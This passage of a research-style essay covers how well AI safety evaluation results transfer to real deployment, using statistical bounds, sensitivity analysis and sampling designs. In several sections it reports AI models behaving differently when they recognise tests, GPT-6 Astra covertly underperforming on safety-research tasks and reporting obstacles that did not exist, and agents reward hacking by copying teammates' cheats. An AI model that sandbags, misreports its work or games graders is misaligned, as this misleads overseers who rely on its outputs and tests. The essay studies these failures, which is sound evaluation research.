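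The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained two models not to take covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Apollo Research reports that covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The evaluations differed from the training tasks, so the result carries over to some new settings.

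All 26 were tests, however, and the training also made the models reason more often about whether they were being tested. Covert actions increased when researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they added it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the improvement depends on the models' awareness of being tested. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to deployment, because a test without that reasoning still differs from real use.

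Newer models make it harder to judge whether test results carry over to deployment. In its alignment evaluations, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the news site Transformer reports that Astra was also much more likely to mention that it was being tested, and that Apollo Research found its own tests of Astra less useful as a result. The lower violation rate could mean that Astra is safer, that it recognises tests more often, or both. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

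### The same coding task under two descriptions

Raman and colleagues think that test results carry over better in fields such as coding, where an evaluator can run the system in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. Experience with long-running agents gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model internally saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

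In November 2026, OpenAI published a more controlled result in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Researchers had noticed that when they asked GPT-6 Astra to help with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, they prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, they changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable.

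Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. Someone who used Astra's score on ordinary coding tasks to predict its usefulness for safety research would have expected it to complete about 16% of the items instead of 10%.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what the gap was associated with. The gap was 5 points without the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points without those in which its reasoning also showed an intention to hide that it was helping less. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This links the gap to the doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it. The doubts were more common in safety tasks, so removing the runs that contained them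 leaves two groups of runs that were selected differently.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model considers the tasks dubious and doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

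Both versions of each task were tests, so the 6-point gap may differ from the gap in real work. OpenAI also examined its staff's everyday use of Codex, its coding agent. IT之家 reports that Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, a difference in the same direction as in the test. But these figures include only explicit decisions, and the reasoning contained no obvious decision of this kind in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers.

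The behaviour could also make other evaluations less reliable. One researcher using Astra to build an evaluation of sabotage by models made no progress for days until they switched to a different model. Someone who hadn't thought of switching might have concluded that the method didn't work.

### From lone agents to groups

Evaluators usually test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly deploy agents that read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether a failure rate measured on lone agents holds for groups. The failure was reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited code written to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task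 they couldn't complete as specified.

Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. A test of 1,000 lone agents that found 70 cheats would give a narrow confidence interval of about 5.6% to 8.8%, but the rate among agents who could see an accepted cheat was more than ten times as high.

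The teams also cheated in the first round, at a rate of 33%, when the shared file was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents received an empty file without it, only 4 of 68 did. The increase from 7% to 33% therefore came mostly from wording. An evaluator who tested lone agents with the team's exact instructions would have seen most of that increase but missed the further increase to 94%.

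Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. In another, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

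However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So no single factor converts a lone agent's failure rate into a group's. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads once it starts but are weaker evidence of how often it would start in a real company.

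### When the direction of the difference is known

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that test results can support some claims about deployment even if the failure rates in testing and use differ. A failure in a test shows that the model can fail in that way, whatever the rate in use. If an evaluator knows which rate is higher, the test also gives an upper or lower limit on the rate in use. A test that makes failures more likely than in ordinary use, for instance because experts wrote the prompts to provoke them, gives an upper limit. A test in which the model hides the behaviour gives a lower limit.

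Whether that helps depends on the decision. For the company that will release its assistant only if it fails less than 2% of the time, there are four cases:

| Failure rate in the test | If the test overstates failures | If the test understates failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At most 1% in use, so release | At least 1% in use, so undecided |
| 3% | At most 3% in use, so undecided | At least 3% in use, so do not release |

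The company's 1% is therefore enough to justify a release only if its test is harsher than real use in the relevant contexts. In the medical trial, knowing whether the test was harsher or easier than real use would have supported the claim that people using the models succeed at most 95% of the time, which is true but would have been little help to a health service.

Evaluators also need evidence on whether tests understate or overstate failures in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models can detect evaluations, describes effects in both directions. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that tests understate covert actions for the two models they trained, but the direction could differ for other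 models or behaviours. Placing test cases in real deployment traffic would be a more direct check.

The direction of a difference between test and deployment results may hold on average but not in every stratum. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on exam questions with their users' scores in 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam scores were higher than users' scores at naming conditions in all 30, but higher than their scores at choosing a course of action in only 26. An evaluator who treated exam scores as an upper limit on users' success at the second task would have been wrong in four combinations, even though the limit held on average.

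## Bounds and tipping points for untested groups

In the company's example, context C has no test at all. The evaluator can still calculate the deployment rate for every possible failure rate in C, which none of the robustness checks did.

### Worst-case bounds

C makes up 5% of real use, and A and B together contribute 0.95 points to the failure rate, so

deployment rate = 0.95% + 0.05 × (failure rate in C)

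C's failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the worst-case bounds on the deployment rate are 0.95% and 5.95%. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, for data with missing outcomes. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general version, in which the population rate is a weighted sum of an observed part and a missing part. Without further assumptions, the rate in the missing part can be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds are therefore exactly as wide as the missing share, which is 5 percentage points here, and testing more prompts from A and B wouldn't narrow them.

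The data from A and B can't rule out either end. The same holds for comparisons between systems. *COVER* (2026) describes how to evaluate a router, a program that picks which team of AI models should handle each task. If the chosen team scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best team tried scores 0.8, the chosen team is at least 0.1 below the best available team. The gap may be as large as 0.3, because an untried team might have scored 1.

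Researchers often avoid the bounds by assuming that missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". In the company's example, this is the homogeneity assumption, and it shrinks the interval from 0.95–5.95% to a single figure, 1%. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

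Critics often complain that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's average effect often include zero. The company has the same problem because its 2% limit lies inside the bounds. With a 6% limit, it could have released the assistant without knowing anything about C.

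### The tipping point

The company only needs to know whether C's failure rate is high enough to change the decision. Setting the deployment rate to 2% gives a tipping point of (2% − 0.95%) ÷ 0.05 = 21%. If C fails less often than that, the assistant meets the company's limit.

This calculation treats the 1% rate in A and B as exact. If they really fail 1.5% of the time, they contribute 1.425 points, and the tipping point drops to 11.5%. In general, if a is the failure rate in the tested contexts, L the limit and w the untested share,

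tipping point = a + (L − a) ÷ w

The table gives the tipping point for several shares. The last column uses the top of the Wilson interval for the test, 1.83%.

| C's share of real use | A and B fail 1% of the time | 1.5% of the time | 1.83% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 21% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 6% | 4% | 2.7% |

Reporting only the 21% tipping point makes the decision look safer than it is, since an error of half a percentage point in the failure rate for the tested contexts almost halves it. The share of use that falls in context C matters as much. A customer whose staff spend 20% of their time in C should worry if the failure rate there exceeds 6%. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that AI providers report performance by task category so that each organisation can apply its own mix. If providers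 also named the categories they hadn't tested, customers could work out their own tipping points.

### When the deployment mixture is wrong

The shares themselves may be wrong, and the error this causes also has a limit. As before, let v be a stratum's share of the test, w its share of real use and r its failure rate. The error is the sum of (v − w) × r. deVadoss bounds it in two steps. First, the differences v − w add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant μ from every rate doesn't change the sum. Second, if μ is halfway between the lowest and highest rates, no rate is further from μ than half the spread s between them. So

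|Σ (v − w) r| = |Σ (v − w)(r − μ)| ≤ (s ÷ 2) × Σ |v − w| = TV × s

TV is the total variation distance between the two mixtures, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. It equals the fraction of cases that would have to move to another stratum to turn one mixture into the other.

Groups A, B and C made up 80%, 20% and 0% of the company's test, but they make up 80%, 15% and 5% of real use. The total variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the differences, (0 + 5 + 5) / 2, or 5%. If C's failure rate can be anything up to 100%, the spread in rates between groups is at most 99 points, so the error is at most 5% × 99, or 4.95 points. Adding this to the reported 1% gives an upper end of 5.95%, the same as before.

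The transfer bound is most useful when every stratum has test data and only the mixture is uncertain. Suppose A fails 0.25% of the time and B 4%, there is no C, and the company thinks its estimate of B's share could be off by 10 points either way. The estimated deployment failure rate can then be off by at most 10% × 3.75, or 0.375 points. With more strata the bound can be loose, because it uses the full spread in failure rates even if usage has shifted only between strata with similar rates.

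A company also has a reason to misreport the mixture. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments whose owners could declare their own mixture before an audit. Deployments whose true failure rate exceeded the limit had a 0.2% chance of passing with honest shares and a 46% chance when owners shifted weight to their safest contexts. Penalizing declared shares that didn't match the real traffic brought the chance of passing back to about 0.2%, but that only works if someone independent can see the traffic.

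### The cost of deciding without the missing data

The bounds also show how badly a decision could turn out. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. deVadoss cites the earlier preprint *Beyond AI leaderboards* (2026) for the result that if an audit misses a fraction ρ of deployment, the worst-case regret is at least ρ/2, however precise the audit is elsewhere.

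Suppose two assistants fail equally often in A and B, but in C one never fails and the other always does, and nobody has tested either in C. The test data are the same whichever one fails, so any decision rule picks the first assistant with the same probability π in both cases. The expected regret is 5% × π if the first assistant is the one that always fails in C, and 5% × (1 − π) if it is the one that never does. At least one of these is 2.5 percentage points or more, half of C's share.

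A limit on how much the assistants' failure rates can differ in C lowers the floor. With a limit of 10 points, the same argument gives a floor of 0.25 points instead of 2.5. A known advantage in A and B also lowers the floor if the company can't choose separately for each context. Suppose the new assistant fails 1% of the time in A and B and the old one 3%. The new one is then 1.9 points better before C is counted. C can change that by up to 5 points either way, so the new assistant's overall advantage lies between −3.1 and +6.9 points.

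For such cases, Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret. Under the formula that *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) attributes to him, the company should give the new assistant to 6.9 ÷ (3.1 + 6.9) = 69% of users. The largest possible regret is then 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 if everyone gets the new assistant and 6.9 if everyone keeps the old one.

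The rule can also lead a company to ignore its data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye for an experiment whose findings may not carry over to the people affected by the decision. If the possible gap between the two settings is small compared with the sampling error, the best rule under minimax regret is to follow the experiment. As the possible gap grows, the best rule becomes a random choice that depends less and less on the result, until it matches the rule someone would use without any data. This follows from planning for the worst case. A company that thinks C is probably much like A could instead put probabilities on C's failure rate and minimise the expected harm.

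### Narrowing the bounds with a sensitivity parameter

An evaluator can assume a limit on how much C's failure rate differs from those of A and B. This is a weaker assumption than equal failure rates, but stronger than no assumption. The number that sets the limit is called a sensitivity parameter. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed this approach to deal with unmeasured confounders, which are hidden differences between people who receive a treatment and people who don't.

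In the 1980s Paul Rosenbaum proposed a parameter Γ for studies that match treated people with similar untreated ones. Two people who look alike on every measured characteristic may differ in their odds of treatment by a factor of up to Γ. The researcher raises Γ until the conclusion fails. The E-value, from Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2017, is a tipping point in a single formula. If a treatment multiplies a risk by RR, a confounder could explain the whole effect only if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least

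E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a doubled risk, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed judging such numbers by asking how strong the hidden confounder would have to be compared with a measured one, such as gender.

In the company's example, an obvious parameter is k, the number of times more often that C fails than A and B do. The deployment rate is then a × (0.95 + 0.05k). With a at 1%, the company's limit holds up to k = 21. With a at 1.5% it holds up to about 7.7, and with a at 1.83% up to about 2.9. (After a test with no failures, k is useless, because any multiple of zero is zero. The evaluator would have to limit C's rate directly or start from the upper bound on a.)

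*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar parameter to assess changes to AI agents. It uses a log of 7,200 runs of a coding agent to study what would happen if a safety gate refused the agent's riskiest commands and let it try again. The log contains no refusals, so there is no data on what the agent does after one. One version of the gate would first have stepped in during 14% of the runs, and another during 41%. Based on the log alone, the rate of harmful runs was between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first version and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so the log isn't enough to determine whether either version would stay within it.

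Zhao and colleagues then reran the unresolved part of those runs from saved states. A rerun may differ from what would have happened live, so they define γ as the largest difference that restoring a saved state could make to the probability of any outcome. They prove that this difference can shift the overall harm rate by at most γ times the unresolved share. The second gate's harm rate in live use was 16.5%, 8.5 points under the limit, and the unresolved share was about 35%. Ignoring sampling error, the reruns could no longer show that this gate was safe if γ reached 8.5 ÷ 35, or about 24 percentage points.

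### Predicting a country from six others

A single parameter may be too crude when strata differ in several ways at once. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) used randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in seven countries. They predicted the loans' effect on household revenue in one country from the trials in the other six, then compared the prediction with that country's own trial.

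The six countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. Their squares and interactions brought the number of terms to nine, but six countries provide only five independent comparisons. The data therefore left four combinations of terms undetermined, and surveying more households in the same countries wouldn't have changed that.

The arithmetic of their simplest example also works for failure rates. Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time in short English chats and 2.2% in long Turkish ones, and the effects of length and language add up. Together they add 1.2 points, but the data don't show how much comes from each, so without further assumptions the failure rate in short Turkish chats could be almost anything. If neither effect can exceed 1 point in either direction, the Turkish effect must be between 0.2 and 1 point, and the rate is between 1.2% and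 2.0%. A limit of 0.5 points would contradict the data, because the two effects could then add up to at most 1 point.

For the loans, Boyarsky and colleagues added three assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| No term has an effect above one standard deviation of revenue | Could be positive or negative | Could be positive or negative |
| Higher interest rates don't make loans more beneficial | Interval 8.9% narrower | Interval 30.3% narrower |
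| No squared or interaction term matters more than any direct one | 97.9% narrower: 37 to 127 | 1.1% narrower: −1,653 to 4,763 |
| Result of the country's own trial | 79.8 | 80.9 |

The predicted interval for Bosnia contains the right answer, but almost all of its precision comes from the third assumption. A milder version of that assumption, which compares each interaction only with the terms it combines, narrowed the original interval by 4.3%. Sampling error widens the limits for Bosnia to −1,070 and 1,407. In four of seven ways of splitting the data, no set of effects fit both the estimates and the assumptions. The sign of the effect also remained unresolved when any one of the six countries was left out.

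Boyarsky and colleagues advise researchers to choose the assumptions and their ranges before running the analysis, add them one at a time, and report the combinations that don't work. An evaluator who reported only the final row for Bosnia would present a narrow interval around the right answer without showing readers how fragile it was.

### Whether the parameter is just a guess

One objection is that the evaluator has replaced one untestable assumption with another. Nobody has tested C, so "C fails at most five times as often" is no better supported by data than "C fails equally often".

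That is true, but the parameter expresses the disagreement as one number that others can see and challenge. It often doesn't need to be known precisely. If one engineer expects C to fail 3% of the time and another expects 15%, both can support a release when the tipping point is 21%. If it is 11.5%, only the first can, and they know that they disagree about C's failure rate.

Evaluators can also compare the parameter with differences already measured, as Cinelli and Hazlett do with measured confounders. The company's own data are little help here, since A and B have the same observed rate. Three gaps measured in other AI systems are more useful: the gap between Claude Mythos Preview's overall failure rate and its rate on controlled substances, the gap between Vaid's lone agents and those that saw an accepted cheat, and the gap between medical chatbots alone and people using them.

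| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to break the company's limit | 1% | 21% | 21 | 20 |
| Controlled substances, Mythos Preview | 2.2% | over 25% | over 11 | over 22 |
| Agents that saw an accepted cheat | 7% | 94% | 13 | 87 |
| People using medical chatbots | 5% | over 65% | about 13 | over 60 |

As a ratio, the 21 needed looks larger than any of these gaps, though the Mythos Preview figure is only a minimum. In percentage points, all three gaps are larger than the 20 needed. The scales give different answers because the lower rate in each gap was above the company's 1%, so the same increase in points produces a smaller ratio. There is no neutral way to choose between the scales, so it makes sense to choose one before looking at the results, or to show both.

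These three comparisons are well known because the gaps were large, while the same model's results across seven languages differed only slightly. An evaluator could choose whichever kind of comparison supports the answer they want. Using a comparison makes a guess about an untested group easier to criticise, but the group's failure rate is still unmeasured.

### When the missing group differs in kind

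Comparing the parameter with past differences works best when C differs from A and B in the same ways that tested contexts differ from one another. If A, B and C are in different languages, the gap between A and B is some guide. But suppose the assistant can only answer questions in A and B, while C is a customer's private network where it can also delete files. The assistant can't delete the wrong file in A or B, so a multiple of their failure rate has no clear meaning in C.

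In the microcredit study, Boyarsky and colleagues could detect some of these cases by measuring how much of the difference between the left-out country and the average of the other six lay in directions in which those six didn't vary. The share was 46% for Bosnia and 89% for Morocco, where the assumptions did little to narrow the interval. An evaluator could similarly list the features of C, such as its language, tools and permissions, and check which of them vary among the tested contexts, but this works only for features that somebody thought to list. Boyarsky and colleagues also say that their analysis can't detect a failure of its basic model, in which the effects of site characteristics add up.

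New kinds of failure are common enough to take seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that pre-deployment tests can't anticipate every way a system might fail. It cites models that made more errors in use than other models with similar benchmark scores.

A different kind of failure can also be more harmful. If one failure in C does as much damage as ten elsewhere, the company can count it ten times, which lowers the tipping point for C from 21% to (2% − 0.95%) ÷ 0.5 = 2.1%. The 2% limit then applies to harm, measured in ordinary failures.

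When no parameter is defensible, the evaluator must rely on the worst-case bounds, but the company can still control C's share of use. With a 1% failure rate in A and B, the total stays under 2% even if C always fails, as long as C makes up no more than about 1% of use. With a 1.5% rate in A and B, C's share must stay below about 0.5%. Blocking the assistant on private networks would remove C from the calculation, provided the block works.

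Splitting C can help too. Zhao and colleagues extend their analysis to strata that each have their own error limit, and an evaluator can set limits for parts of C in the same way. Suppose that 4.5% of real use is ordinary questions on private networks, which the evaluator can argue fail at most 5% of the time, and 0.5% is file management, for which there is no defensible limit. The highest possible deployment rate is then

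0.95% + 0.045 × 5% + 0.005 × 100% = 1.675%

The company could release the assistant on that basis, but not if A and B fail 1.5% of the time, because the same sum then gives 2.15%. The calculation also depends on the 5% limit for the ordinary questions in C, which the company could check with a modest number of those questions.

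## Designs that test the assumption directly

Sensitivity analysis shows how badly context C would have to perform to change the company's decision. Measuring how C actually performs requires new data from a design that tests the assumption directly. Several such designs exist, each testing a different assumption of equal rates, and some cost very little.

### Sampling small strata on purpose

C's tipping point is a 21% failure rate if A and B fail 1% of the time and 11.5% if they fail 1.5% of the time. By the zero-failure bound, 13 failure-free prompts from C rule out a 21% rate with 95% confidence, because 0.79^13 is below 5%. Ruling out 11.5% takes 25 failure-free prompts, and ruling out 5.2%, the tipping point at the top of the confidence interval for A and B, takes only 56. More prompts from A and B would only make the tipping point more precise.

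Thirteen prompts are the minimum, but a test that small would often be inconclusive. If C's true failure rate is 5%, safely below the tipping point, all 13 prompts would pass only 51% of the time, and a single failure would mean that 21% could not be ruled out. The evaluator can't simply add prompts until the result looks good, because that invalidates the 95% confidence level. A better design fixes the number of prompts at 50 in advance and accepts up to five failures. Passing this test also rules out 21% with 95% confidence, and a context with a 5% failure rate would pass it 96% of the time.

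The prompts have to be drawn independently from real requests in C, and getting them may be the main expense. If C is a customer's private network, the customer has to supply the requests or run the test.

Testing a small subgroup takes many more cases when an evaluator waits for them to turn up by chance. deVadoss calculates how many cases an audit needs to guarantee that a subgroup's failure rate is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing a subgroup with a true rate of 2%, the audit needs 312 cases from that subgroup. If the auditor samples cases in proportion to use, this requires 31,200 cases in total for a subgroup with 1% of use and 3,120 for one with 10%. An auditor who can pick the subgroup's cases directly needs 312 in either case.

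That hundredfold saving depends on knowing which cases belong to the subgroup before testing them, which is easy when the subgroup is a language but hard when it is something like "users in a crisis". Guarantees for many subgroups at once require more test cases per subgroup, because the auditor has to divide the allowed error among them. An evaluator who oversamples a stratum must weight it back down to its share of real use before reporting an overall rate.

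### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of prompts, the question is how many each stratum should get. If stratum k has a share w of real use, a failure rate r and n test prompts, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

Σ w² r(1 − r) ÷ n

One more prompt in a stratum reduces the variance by about w² r(1 − r) ÷ n². At the best division this gain is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a prompt would help. So n must be proportional to

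w × √(r(1 − r))

This is the Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives more prompts to strata that are large or have variable results. Suppose C fails 10% of the time and A and B fail 1%. These are three ways to divide 1,000 prompts:

| Allocation | A | B | C | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of C's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.37 points | 4.2 points |
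| Neyman | 727 | 136 | 137 | 0.35 points | 2.6 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.45 points | 1.6 points |

The Neyman allocation barely improves the overall estimate, though it nearly triples the sample from C. Real evaluations show similarly modest gains. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by how confident the model said it was, then simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points with equal numbers per confidence level, 2.46 with proportional numbers and 2.41 with the Neyman allocation, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of 200. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions by how much a stand-in model's answers varied in meaning. Equal and proportional allocation each had about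 91% of the squared error of plain random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation had about 84%.

The Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to find. If C's true failure rate is 10%, a pilot of ten prompts will show no failures 35% of the time, and the evaluator will then estimate that C's results don't vary and give it no more prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that noise from a small pilot can make the method worse than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a remedy that works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws each stratum's variance at random from the values that the data still allow, then places the next samples where they would help most. A stratum with few results has a wide range of possible variances, so it keeps getting samples. A simpler precaution is to give every stratum a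 minimum number of prompts.

All of this serves the overall rate. A company that wants to find its worst context does better with equal numbers.

### Breadth against depth

An evaluator also has to decide how many variants of each prompt, or repeated runs of each task, to pay for. Testing one case thoroughly relies on the assumption that other cases behave alike, and testing many cases once relies on the assumption that repeated runs do. If writing a new template costs c times as much as adding a variant, and ρ is the correlation between variants of a template, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

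m = √(c(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

variants per template. With c = 10, that is nine or ten variants when ρ is 0.1, about three when it is 0.5, and one when it is 0.9.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, studied the same trade-off at three levels. Five AI systems wrote programs that draw mechanical parts. Each part type had a template, each system wrote several programs per template, and each program had 16 possible edits, such as a thicker wall or a wider hole, that might break it. For q templates, g programs per template and k edits per program, the variance of a system's estimated failure rate is

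σ_T² ÷ q + σ_G² ÷ (qg) + (1/k − 1/16) σ_E² ÷ (qg)

where the three σ² terms measure how much results vary between templates, between programs for one template, and between edits to one program. Testing all 16 edits removes the last term and leaves the others untouched.

Yang and colleagues gave each system the same budget and compared a shallow design, with four edits per program, to a deep design, with all 16. For the system with the cheapest programs, the shallow design covered 46 templates with four programs each, and the deep design covered 48 templates with one program each. The deep design's error was 69% larger, even though it measured every program's failure rate exactly. For a system whose programs cost 16 times as much, the deep design used 30 programs instead of 46, and its error was 58% smaller.

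The evaluator needs a calibration run to tell in advance which case applies, and the full run took two to six times the resources of the evaluation itself. The designs tailored with it still did slightly worse on average than testing all 16 edits for every system. Yang and colleagues recommend calibration mainly for evaluations that will run many times.

Breadth can also mean covering more topics. Klearman and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote new queries to fill the gaps they had found in the medical search benchmark NFCorpus. With a similar number of queries, the share of topic clusters touched by at least one query rose from 51% to 90%, leaving 36 clusters untouched instead of 182. They also tested three search methods on two clusters that the benchmark had never covered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the three scored 0.80 to 0.87 on cancer cell lines and 0.34 to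 0.48 on statistical methods, so no single average could have been right for both.

The weak point is that a language model wrote the new queries, so they cover the documents' topics but may not resemble what people ask. In a blog post about the work, Klearman and colleagues describe a customer project with this problem. They worked closely with the customer to build a test set and tuned a search system until it scored very well, but then found that real queries looked different.

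### Planted failures

A positive control tests whether the grader catches failures equally often in every stratum. The evaluator plants known failures in each stratum and counts how many the grader flags. If it flags 14 of 14, its sensitivity in that stratum is at least 80%, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, the grader caught 80% of failures in context A and 40% in B. Five planted failures in B would probably have exposed the problem, since the grader would have caught all five only 1% of the time. Finding 14 natural failures in a context where the model fails 4% of the time would take about 350 human-graded prompts.

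A test set of planted failures also needs clean runs, because a grader that flags everything would catch every failure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a test set of 637 pairs, each containing a recorded agent run with an inserted fault and a clean version of the same run. The faults come from 13 families, including fabricated claims and exploits of the grading. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which equals Se + Sp − 1, the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen correction. An evaluator could therefore correct each family's failure rate with its own divisor, estimated from about 49 pairs per family.

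Few evaluations have that many. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that its detectors made no mistakes on 21 control runs with known outcomes. But the runs cover seven kinds of failure, an average of three each, and three correct results out of three are compatible with an error rate as high as 63%.

The control can also be a model known to have the harmful behaviour, but Kaur's calculations show why the evaluator needs a safe model as well. The expert whose one failed campaign cut the odds that a model was risky by a factor of 9 would have succeeded against only 10% of acceptable models. If the expert would have succeeded against 85% of them, one failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failed campaigns by a factor of 7.6. The reported attack success rate would be the same in both cases.

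Planted failures show only how well a test finds failures that somebody knew how to plant. Natural failures may be harder to spot.

### The same tasks in several contexts

If an evaluator tests different tasks in contexts A and B, a difference in failure rates could come from the tasks or from the context. A crossed design runs the same tasks in every context, so the tasks can't explain the difference. It also needs less data to detect a difference. Suppose 2 of 200 tasks fail in A and 8 of 200 fail in B. If the two sets of tasks are separate, a gap this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. If the tasks are the same and the 2 that fail in A also fail in B, then 6 tasks changed outcome, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

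*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* uses this design for one factor, the presence of a hazard. Its 16 models attempted tasks with and without a planted hazard, and it reports the share of successes lost when the hazard was present. When the hazard was a planted instruction that the agent should have ignored, the loss was 3.6% in an email app and 24.3% in a phone app. Someone who had tested only email would have concluded that these agents almost ignore such instructions. However, the tasks also differed between the apps, so the design is crossed for the hazard but not for the app, and some of the gap may come from the tasks.

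Crossing 200 tasks with three contexts, seven languages and two versions of the system prompt takes 8,400 runs. The evaluator can instead run each task in a random selection of the 42 combinations, but estimates for combinations with little data then depend on the assumption that the effects of context, language and prompt are additive.

### Predictions registered in advance

An evaluator who claims that failure rates carry over to new domains can test this by predicting the rate in a domain nobody has examined. The evaluator records the prediction, its margin of error and the definition of a failure before anyone examines the domain. METR's leave-one-family-out checks were similar but used results the analysts already had, so those results could have influenced their choice of method.

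Yang and colleagues preregistered ten comparisons in their study of mechanical parts. Using 24 calibration templates, they predicted for each system whether deeper testing would reduce the error on 48 other templates, and nine of the ten predictions were correct. All ten were correct on a second set of templates with six new families of parts. But they had first recalibrated on some of these templates, so they tested the predictions on new templates but not on families absent from calibration.

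*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a harder test, comparing forecasts of how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release with the rates in real use. The forecasts, which covered 20 categories for GPT-5.4, were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. That is a good result for misbehaviour in products with so many users, but it would not settle the company's decision, because a forecast of 1% that may be off by a factor of five allows anything from 0.2% to 5%. A language model also graded both the simulated and the real conversations, so the comparison would not reveal failures that the grader missed in both.

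The sample size here is the number of domains, however many prompts each contains. Ten correct predictions in ten domains are compatible with a method that fails in up to 26% of domains. This figure assumes the ten were drawn at random from the domains that matter.

### Human labels in every stratum

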